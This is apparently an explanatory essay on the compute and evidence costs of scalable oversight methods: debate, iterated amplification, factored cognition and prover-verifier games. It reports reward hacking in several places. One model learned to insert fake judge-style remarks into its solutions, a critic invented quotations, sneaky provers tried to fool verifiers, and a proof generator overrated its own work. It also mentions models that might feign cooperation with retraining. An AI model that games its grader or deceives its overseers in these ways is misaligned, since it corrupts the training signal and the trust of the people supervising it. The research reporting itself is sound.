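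In a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, Google DeepMind then tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate's advantage was small or absent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for a judge who couldn't read the source. A lab's grader can normally read the whole rollout, so those gains may not carry over to training.

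Two early projects trained the debaters. At Anthropic in 2023, debaters based on Claude 2 each wrote one long argument for a judge that was also based on Claude 2. Training raised the debaters' rating by 100 Elo points, enough to beat untrained debaters about 64% of the time. Bowman reported that the judge also became more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, says earlier training work failed to show a significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama by having it debate itself, and their judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could show an improvement in the judge but not in the debaters' own answers.

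### A critic against a lone judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the answers themselves in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge.

In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, before the judge decided, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote a short argument that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

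The researchers had the correct answers but didn't use them in either training method. They used the answers only to measure accuracy and to train a third version of the model, with a program as its grader.

| Grader used in training | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
| --- | --- |
| Lone AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

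The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the program. Debate therefore made the trained model slightly more capable than a lone AI judge did, contrary to the sceptical argument that oversight would weaken it.

The larger benefit appeared later in training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas the model trained against the judge alone got worse after its peak, even as its reward kept rising. That model learned to add remarks to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

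The two-point difference in the table understates the benefit of debate, because the researchers could use the right answers to find the point at which training with a lone judge gave the best results. A lab training a model to write research plans wouldn't have right answers to check against, and might keep training long after the model had begun to deteriorate.

The evidence is still thin, with three runs using the lone judge, four using debate and one using the program. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also warn that on tasks without a clear right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

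Debate also needed careful tuning. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. Even then the critic often quibbled about the wording of problems, and against a weaker judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project in which debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

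### How much more training debate needs

Training with debate took more steps to reach peak accuracy. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its baseline value. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, since the rest trained it to criticize.

Their training method allows a rough estimate of the cost. To train the solver, the system samples a group of solutions to a problem and one critique of each. To train the critic, it takes one solution and samples a group of critiques. With groups of equal size, each solution that trains the solver requires about two critiques and 16 verdicts, compared with no critiques and eight verdicts in the baseline.

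If a critique and its hidden reasoning take as many tokens as a solution, the model generates about three times as many tokens as in the baseline. If a quarter of the learning rate also means four times as many steps, the multiple rises to 12. The real figure is probably lower, since critiques may be shorter than solutions and better tuning might allow faster learning.

A multiple of that size would be hard to accept in a race. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that labs might be able to use an algorithm that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development. But the multiple would apply only to the tasks where a lab used debate, and the lab could keep using programs to grade the rest.

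### Comparisons at equal compute

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a lone judge over the course of training, but did not give the two methods equal compute. Training longer against the lone judge would not have helped, because the model being trained was already getting worse. A lab could instead spend the extra money on a better judge, by using a larger model, giving it more time to reason or retraining it regularly. The researchers didn't compare debate with any of these options. They did try showing the judge two solutions at once and making the solver number its steps, but both did worse than the ordinary lone judge.

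One of their results suggests that a better judge could replace some of the debate. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Adding a turn in which the solver answered the critic helped the weakened judge, and the trained model was then nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge. Letting a small judge think for longer is probably cheaper than having a larger model write another turn.

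Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closer to an equal-compute test in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). It imitated the pressure of training without changing the model. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then calculated which solutions a model would favor if it were trying to persuade a weaker judge. The debaters cost about $500 per question and the judge about $3.

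On competitive programming problems, choosing solutions solely for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. The researchers then let a solver without a critic think for as many tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and on the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, but extra thinking did better on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These results cover only 28 questions, and the debaters could not reason privately before they wrote.

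The two studies differ on whether a lab has to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain from selecting stronger critiques, which suggests that an ordinary model with a suitable prompt would do. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, adding a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than those of a judge alone. The most likely reason is that choosing the best of ten solutions gives a model few chances to find tricks that fool a fixed critic, while a full training run gives it many. If a fixed critic were good enough, each solution would need only one critique, and the estimated token use would fall from three times the baseline to twice.

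### Which judges a debate helps

A critic is worth the expense only if the judge learns something from it. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. Their scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

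Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. A lab could test both conditions on a sample of problems before paying for a training run, though five pairs of models are too few to show that the test is reliable.

The three pairs that benefited improved mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. This helps in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit and cost less.

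*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that AI judges get less from debate than people do, although results varied among the AI judges. This is a problem for labs, because only AI judges are fast and cheap enough to score every rollout. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotage in AI safety research.

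Two models may sometimes help a weak judge more by cooperating than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but the two stronger groups did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. A lab willing to pay for a second model therefore can't assume that debate is the best use of it.

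### Debates that last only a few turns

In theory, debate is efficient because it repeatedly narrows a large disagreement until the judge can check what remains. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can't sustain this exchange for more than a couple of turns before a "decay in accuracy" makes it fail. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.

A first critique often helps, but a rebuttal added nothing measurable in tests by Elasky and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but made results worse on Lean proofs. Researchers have mostly measured the value of one critic and perhaps one reply. They have not tested whether a long debate can let a judge supervise work far beyond its own ability, and a lab that pays for debate today does not get that kind of supervision.

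### Counting the tokens

Debate adds relatively little compute to long tasks if only the tokens in the arguments are counted. Suppose two debaters take three turns each and write 300 tokens per turn. Their 1,800 tokens are 3.6 times the length of a 500-token answer, but only 1.8% of a 100,000-token rollout by a coding agent.

However, each debater also has to read the work and think about it. Suppose a debater reads the whole piece of work and reasons privately for 20,000 tokens before each turn. The table applies the prices Willison lists for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. It leaves out the judge's cost, since a judge working without debaters would also have to read the work.

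| | 500-token answer | 100,000-token rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the original work | $0.025 | $5.00 |
| Debaters' visible arguments | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Debaters' private reasoning | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Debaters' reading of the work | $0.03 | $6.00 |
| Total cost of the debate | $6.12 | $12.09 |
| Debate cost compared with the original work | 245 times | 2.4 times |

The first column mainly shows that short answers need short debates, since it would be unreasonable to use 120,000 tokens of reasoning on a 500-token answer. For the long rollout, the debate adds about 240% to the cost instead of 1.8%. Almost all of that goes to reading and private reasoning, so a word limit on the arguments saves very little.

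A lab could reduce the cost in three ways. If the system stores what each debater has read, each reads the rollout only once and the debate costs about $8. A single critique costs about $2, or 40% of the price of the rollout, and gives much of the benefit found so far. Holding the full debate on a tenth of rollouts would add about 24% to the cost of generating all the rollouts, and the lab could train a reward model on those verdicts to score the rest.

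Training the debaters takes resources beyond those needed to score finished work, because the system has to generate more critiques and the model learns more slowly. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, which saves memory but may let learning one role interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this interference but double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues also report that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general.

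### Waiting for the verdict

Debate takes time as well as compute. A debater can't answer an argument its opponent hasn't finished, so the turns have to happen in order. Adding chips lets a lab hold more debates at once but doesn't remove that wait. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, a turn with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and 300 of argument takes about 3.4 minutes, and six turns take about 20. If both debaters write at the same time in each of three rounds, as Elasky and colleagues had them do, the debate takes about ten minutes, but neither can reply to the other until the next round.

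A 20-minute debate would take ten times as long as Microsoft's median rollout for instruction following, but about a fifth as long as the 93-minute median for software engineering.

The effect of the delay depends on how the lab schedules training. In synchronous training, the system waits for every score in a batch before it updates the model, so one slow debate can leave many chips idle. In asynchronous training, the chips start new rollouts while earlier ones wait for a verdict. This keeps the chips busy as long as there is other work to do, but the debates still require the same amount of computation, on chips that could otherwise generate rollouts.

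The delay also adds to a rollout's age. If a lab updates its model every five minutes, a 93-minute rollout is already about 19 steps old when it finishes, and a 20-minute debate adds another four. The total of about 23 steps is well within Microsoft's 40-step limit. At one update per minute, the rollout would be too old even before the debate began. For long tasks, the rollout causes most of the delay, and debate matters mainly when the rollout is already close to the limit.

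### Alignment methods that use more compute

In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown and Stephen McAleer make the case for using a lot of computation, which the sceptical argument treats as something to minimise. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, presented McAleer's slides and pointed out where the two disagreed.

McAleer argues that a little alignment training at the end won't be enough for models that have had large amounts of reinforcement learning. A model might learn to distinguish the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. Monitoring it with small, trusted models might not help either, because a stronger model could eventually outsmart them. McAleer concludes that alignment methods should run throughout reinforcement learning and improve with compute, as the models' capabilities do.

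McAleer's talk gives two examples of such methods, adversarial training and scalable oversight. In adversarial training, one model searches for outputs that fool a grader, and the grader learns from its mistakes. This requires known right answers, so a lab would have to hope that the grader stayed reliable on other tasks. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks without known answers.

Brown disagrees with two of the premises. Brown thinks that large-scale reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking but doesn't create a fundamentally different one, and that weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones because monitoring is an easier task. If they can, a lab could rely on cheap judges for longer and would have less reason to pay for debate. The deterioration that Kenton and colleagues saw with a lone judge is evidence against using one as a training grader.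 It is weaker evidence against using one as a monitor, because the model doesn't learn from the monitor's verdicts.

McAleer's argument justifies debate's cost only if more compute improves the oversight. It does in one way, because a critic that prevents reward hacking lets a lab keep training without making the model worse. But in the runs by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy with the critic leveled off about 40% of the way through, below the level the model reached when a program graded it. Longer critiques made the judge easier to exploit, and extra debate turns have had mixed results.

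*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but the chance fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger. A lab would not yet know how to turn a tenfold increase in spending on debate into better oversight.

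### Price or weak evidence?

No lab has publicly reported using full debate in production training, so it is known to be used only in research. Cost is part of the reason, but the weak evidence that debate helps is a bigger part.

Labs pay for expensive oversight when they can see the benefit, as Anthropic does with code reviews that usually cost $15–25 each. A single critique of a long rollout would cost far less at the prices used here. If price were the main obstacle, labs would still have reason to use debate on a small share of their most important rollouts, or to use one critic instead of a full debate. They may be doing so without disclosing it.

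Before 2026, labs had little reason to expect that paying for debate training would give them a better model. The published gains were mostly in judges' accuracy, often when the judge lacked information that a real grader would have. *Empirical Progress on Debate* said the missing step was training models to be more accurate. The talk also suggested that labs would need to invest in debate as they have in human feedback before it could give a competitive result. Cost matters most at this stage, because a lab has to pay for many tuning runs before it knows whether the method works.

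The best result so far from training with debate is on mathematics, where checking answers with a program is both cheaper and more accurate. Labs need debate for tasks such as judging research plans, where no program can check the answer, but without a way to check answers, it is also hard to show that debate helps. Cheaper compute would make the experiments easier to run but would not solve this problem.

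Labs had not adopted debate in production training by December 2026, but Kenton and colleagues had published their study only that August, so it is too early to infer much about how labs will respond to it. The researchers plan to extend debate to tasks without automatic scores. A convincing test would have experts check a sample of the trained model's work, and would compare debate with a single judge given the same total budget.

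## Amplification and the cost of decomposition

Amplification appears to need far more computation than debate because it answers every part of a question and combines the results, while a debate follows one disputed point through an argument and leaves the rest unexamined. The training method never has to work through a whole question at once, though, so computation has been a smaller problem than getting people to split difficult questions into parts that others can answer correctly.

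### The training loop

Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better, an example from Christiano and colleagues. A person could ask separate questions about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, then weigh the answers. Iterated amplification, the method's full name, turns this into a training loop:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
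2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question.
3. A second model studies records of this work and learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
4. The imitator does the person's job on many more questions, with copies of the main model answering the subquestions.
5. The main model learns to give the combined answers directly, and the loop continues with the improved model.

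At first the main model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions they can handle alone. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, improved in a similar way. It searched ahead to find better moves than it would have chosen immediately, then learned to choose those moves without the search. But its search aimed at winning, which a program can check, while amplification has no outside score. A transit design counts as good if the person judges it good after reading the subanswers, so the model is supposed to learn the person's values along with the skill.

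Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple algorithm in place of the person. The imitator needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting questions and combining answers, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions. Teaching a model to split a problem can therefore take far less expert time than teaching it to solve the problem. But there was already a known, tidy way to split each of these toy problems, which isn't true of a transit plan.

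### When training repays the tree

Suppose a model answers a hard question by splitting it into five parts, splitting each of those into five, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 5⁴ = 625 questions, and the whole tree takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 model calls, compared with one call for a model that has learned to answer directly.

Training repays its cost once the lab has answered enough questions:

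number of questions > training cost / (781 − 1)

The computation needed for training depends on how the lab produces its examples. Iterated amplification splits each question only once, because the current model already answers the subquestions directly. With five subquestions, that takes about six calls. In the toy experiments, producing an example used about as much computation as training on it, so the method doubled the computation per question. On that basis, each example takes the equivalent of 12 calls. Four rounds of training, one per level, with 100,000 examples each would take the equivalent of 4.8 million calls, and the lab would save that much computation after about 6,200 questions. If the lab instead ran the full tree for 100,000 examples, it would need more than 78 million calls and would break even only after about 100,000 questions.

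Either number is small for a popular product, but a lab with a few hundred research plans to judge would do better to run the trees.

Saving human time is a stronger reason to train. Of the 781 calls, 156 involve splitting a question and combining the answers. A person who spent five minutes on each of those 156 would need 13 hours per original question, so the scheme depends on the imitator splitting questions and combining answers well.

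The arithmetic also assumes that the trained model is as good as the tree. In the toy experiments, the trained model was always somewhat less accurate than the system it imitated, and accuracy fell slightly with each level. Deep trees are also fragile. If each of the 781 calls is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right only about 0.04% of the time. A mistake usually does less damage with real questions, since someone who combines five answers may notice that one doesn't fit, but this depends on the person's ability to spot the mistake.

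### People working in small pieces

The toy experiments could not show whether people can split real problems into parts. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested this with *factored cognition*, in which many people solve a problem together while each sees only a small part of it.

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. In most of them, people answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours as a group, and the group finished only a few. Ought believed the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also found that the 90-second limit made people work frantically, and came to prefer limiting how much text they could read and write instead.

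Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes a second experiment, in which programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which nobody had time to find. A participant recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes.

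Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than working alone. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems alone, and most of the problems never received enough attention.

By 2019 Ought had stopped asking people to build answers in pieces, partly because interesting tasks needed extremely large trees of subtasks. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that participants instead divided up the checking of an expert's answer. Ought reasoned that developers should use models trained to do whole tasks for as long as people can evaluate the results. This removes much of the performance penalty, since the model can solve the problem by any method. But the checking trees also grew large. One had reached no verdict after more than two months, though 22 people had worked on 195 assignments.

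Ought (2020) then tried much smaller trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, true or false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review each assessed single steps, and a claim passed only if every step did. The system accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 55% for judges who saw only the claim. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

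The experiment used about 32 judgments per one-page review. At another setting, the system accepted nine false claims. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine, and single steps were still too complicated in eight of the nine. Smaller steps might have helped but would have made the trees bigger. A lab faces the same tradeoff, since simpler judgments are more reliable but it has to pay for more of them.

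Evans announced these results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). In a comment on the post, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that no further updates had appeared. The results are weak evidence against amplification, because strangers with a few hours of practice are poor substitutes for a model trained to do this work. But amplification's central assumption, that people can split hard problems well enough, still has little support.

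### Summarizing books from the bottom up

OpenAI tried a form of amplification on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People wrote or compared summaries for single steps without reading the book.

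A labeler took more than 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as it took to judge or write one step. In the time labelers spent producing 100,000 labels, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Decomposition saved human time because the model did nearly all the steps and people needed to label only a sample of them. Summarizing one passage took a person about 6.5 minutes, including reading, so summarizing all 200 would take nearly 22 hours. Working through the whole tree by hand would take longer than just reading the book.

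Labelers rated the best model's summaries of 40 popular books published after GPT-3's training data was collected. They gave a little over 5% of the summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and about another 15% a 5. On average the summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and many read like lists of events.

Some errors came from cutting up the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A theme that builds through many small details can disappear because no single detail is important enough to reach a chapter summary. Other errors accumulated from one level of summaries to the next, so the book summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps. When the lower summaries were muddled, labelers also agreed less about which higher summary was better, which made the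 training signal worse where it mattered most.

More training on the upper levels didn't solve this. Models trained on the whole tree did about as well as models trained only on the opening passages and one summary of them. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not say why.

The labelers compared each summary only with the text that the model had summarized, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary could score well. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to consult the original book when something looked wrong, but their models could read only short texts, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labelers' job.

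Wu and colleagues also left out amplification's last step, training one model to go straight from book to summary. They expected this to save little computation, because the model would still have to read the whole book, and most of the computation already went into the individual passages. Comparing 781 calls with one assumes that every call takes the same amount of computation. When most of the work is reading, the single call may take nearly as much as the whole tree. With a single call, readers also couldn't use the tree to trace a doubtful sentence in the summary back to the passage it came from.

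### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Even if amplification worked well, a lab would have to combine it with the methods that make models capable. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo considers *prosaic* alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly today's methods. Kokotajlo conjectures that the most capable AI will need the best available algorithms, objectives and training data, and that a project without any one of these will fall badly behind. A lab then has two options:

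- It can train a model under amplification or debate from the start. The scheme then dictates the objective and the data, so the model is weaker or arrives too late.
- It can train the most capable model first and retrain it under the scheme. By then the model may have goals its developers didn't intend, and it might pretend to cooperate with the retraining.

Christiano replied that a lab could train an agent together with a system that answers questions about whatever the agent knows, with each update improving both. He thought the question-answerer probably needed only slightly more training time, because it would only report existing knowledge. A question-answerer added afterwards would know less than the agent and so would be a poor overseer.

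Rohin Shah, reviewing the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, thought joint training made the dilemma much less serious and was reasonably likely to need only fractionally more resources. Kokotajlo doubted that a developer could mix new tasks into an existing process such as the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. In the discussion of *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Shah replied that questions about StarCraft strategy use the same concepts as playing the game. Even for tasks from a completely different domain, Shah guessed that the slowdown would be less than tenfold.

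These were guesses, and Shah acknowledged that the real overhead could be huge. A lab could absorb the few percent at the low end of the range without much trouble, but the nearly tenfold slowdown at the high end is close to the limit of what Irving thought labs might accept even during a pause in AI development.

Kokotajlo later wrote that the second option had gone better than feared, because pretrained language models probably don't pursue goals of their own or understand their situation. A lab can therefore start with a capable pretrained model and apply an oversight scheme to it. But labs now follow pretraining with very large amounts of reinforcement learning, which trains models to act as agents, and a scheme applied after that would face the original problem again. McAleer's proposal to run alignment methods throughout reinforcement learning is close to Christiano's answer.

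### Delegation without amplification's standard

Labs have adopted methods closely related to amplification because they make models more useful. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can pass parts of a job to subagents, according to guides cited in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026). Labs also train models on the results of longer reasoning. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies running models on problems with checkable answers and adding the successful answers or reasoning to the training data for later models.

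*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a still closer relative called *harness distillation*. A developer trains a model inside specialized software that structures its work, then runs it in a simpler setup. The trained model did better in the simpler setup than the original model did with the specialized software. Amplification was meant to offer the same saving, because the developer needs the structure during training but not each time someone uses the model.

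*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a fictional company using "iterated distillation and amplification" to make its models more capable. Methods for improving capabilities do resemble amplification as a method of oversight, but they usually rely on checkable answers to decide what the model should learn. *MultiAgent-OPD* trains teams of agents and scores their answers by exact match with a reference answer. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the clear rewards of mathematics and code as one reason reinforcement learning now works for reasoning models.

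*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points to the same dependence. It notes that systems that automatically design teams of agents have needed correct answers to score their designs, and it tries to replace those answers with weaker human labels. It also says its approach may seem similar to amplification only "at a glance", so not every method that divides up human oversight is a form of amplification.

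| Method | How extra work improves the answer | What decides which answers the model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated amplification | A person, or a model imitating one, combines answers from copies of the model | The person's judgment of the subanswers |
| Recursive book summarization | The model combines its own earlier summaries | Human examples and preferences at single steps |
| Training on successful reasoning | The model reasons for longer or makes more attempts | A check on the final result |

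The approach in the bottom row lacks amplification's main safety property, which is that a person's judgment sets the standard at every level. Under amplification, the model learns an answer because a person who saw the subanswers would have given it. When a lab selects reasoning by its result, the model may also learn whatever else the successful attempts contained. Forethought suggests that behaviors and goals could pass from one model to the next in this way without anyone choosing them. Hubinger describes a version of amplification in which the person and the copies of the model also inspect the model during training, a further safeguard that checking final answers doesn't provide.

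Readable reasoning is a less important difference between amplification and subagents than it might seem. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and their model may learn shortcuts that don't resemble the person's steps. A team of subagents that leaves a record of its messages could be easier to inspect than a model produced by amplification. But subagents create another risk because they can use tools and change files, while the copies in amplification only answer questions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) observes that research on delegation has mostly studied when and to whom an agent should delegate, and has rarely addressed which resources the subagent may use.

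Models also need to learn how to split work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that untrained models made poor use of a system that let them divide long tasks among subagents. Reinforcement learning didn't produce good strategies at modest budgets, even when a language model graded the subagents' work, so the researchers taught the models a strategy through examples. This suggests models can learn to do what Ought's volunteers found difficult, if someone knows a good way to divide the task.

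No lab has disclosed using iterated amplification itself in production training, so its only known use is in research. A doubling of compute is unlikely to explain this, given how much labs already spend on reinforcement learning. As with debate, labs have little need for amplification where a program can check the answers. For other tasks, such as writing research plans, nobody has yet shown that people can split the task up well enough for the combined answer to be worth training on.

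## Verifier training and the selection for capability

In a verifier game, the prover solves the whole problem and learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, so nobody has to find a good way to split up the work.

OpenAI tested a prover-verifier game on grade-school mathematics in 2024, and no lab has publicly reported using the method to train a released model. Two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have since trained models to judge work and used the verdicts as rewards in production training. These verifiers have similar functions, but OpenAI's game reduced the prover's accuracy, while the Chinese labs trained theirs to raise their models' scores.

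### Solutions that people can check

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the final answer right, as in ordinary training. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

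Kirchner and colleagues call an output *legible* if people accept it when it is correct and similar-looking wrong outputs can't fool them. The game therefore needs wrong solutions as well as right ones, which is why it has a sneaky prover. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
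2. The prover, a single model with one prompt for each role, learns to convince that verifier of correct solutions when helpful and of wrong ones when sneaky.

Both models go back to their starting state before the next round, so only the verifier's examples change. A trick that worked in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover has to find a new one, which took more and more training steps. Its early wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single slip, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation.

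Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before any reinforcement learning, and were correct much more often. The prover had learned to satisfy a small model, without information about what people find clear, and the benefit carried over to people.

The verifier had to be much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced poor provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out bad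 tuning as the cause of either failure.

The researchers also tried a version without the two roles, which is closer to how a lab would strengthen an ordinary reward model. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and retrained the verifier on the results each round. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but contractors did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. The test with contractors was a pilot with design flaws, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab can make its grader more robust without making the model's work easier for people to check.

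### The price of legibility

Running the verifier takes very little compute because it is much smaller than the prover. Training the prover takes more, because it starts again each round. Five rounds could take up to five times as much reinforcement learning as one, and half of the prover's training goes to the sneaky role.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for a lab. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% without it. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, so a lab would be very unlikely to accept this one in a product.

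Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so the pressure to be clear may have interfered with the problem-solving. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to write it up.

Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a *solver* only for correctness, then trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. A sneaky translator tried to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee gave it the right answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem.

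The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right. The translator almost always kept the solver's answer, so its versions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee trained a prover with a version of the ordinary game, and it got only 22.3%. They noted that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap.

The translator therefore removed the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check its solutions more easily. They observed only that the solutions became shorter and better structured.

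If the translator does work for people, a lab no longer has to give up accuracy for legibility. Instead, it has a running cost, and only when someone wants to check an answer. If the translation takes as much computation as the original solution, translating every answer doubles the cost of running the model, but translating only the 1% that people check adds 1%. This makes the cost objection to legibility much weaker. However, the translation doesn't record how the solver reached its answer, so it helps people check the result but not inspect the model's reasoning.

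### DeepSeek's proof verifier

OpenAI's game needs problems with known answers. Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to check, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Microsoft avoided judging proofs, whereas Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade them.

An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 problems collected from mathematics competitions. Experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to those with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score, with more reward for a closer prediction.

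Under this scheme, a verifier that gave a bad proof a low score earned full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right.

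The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured that improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a *generator*, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Left to itself, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward gave it a reason to be accurate:

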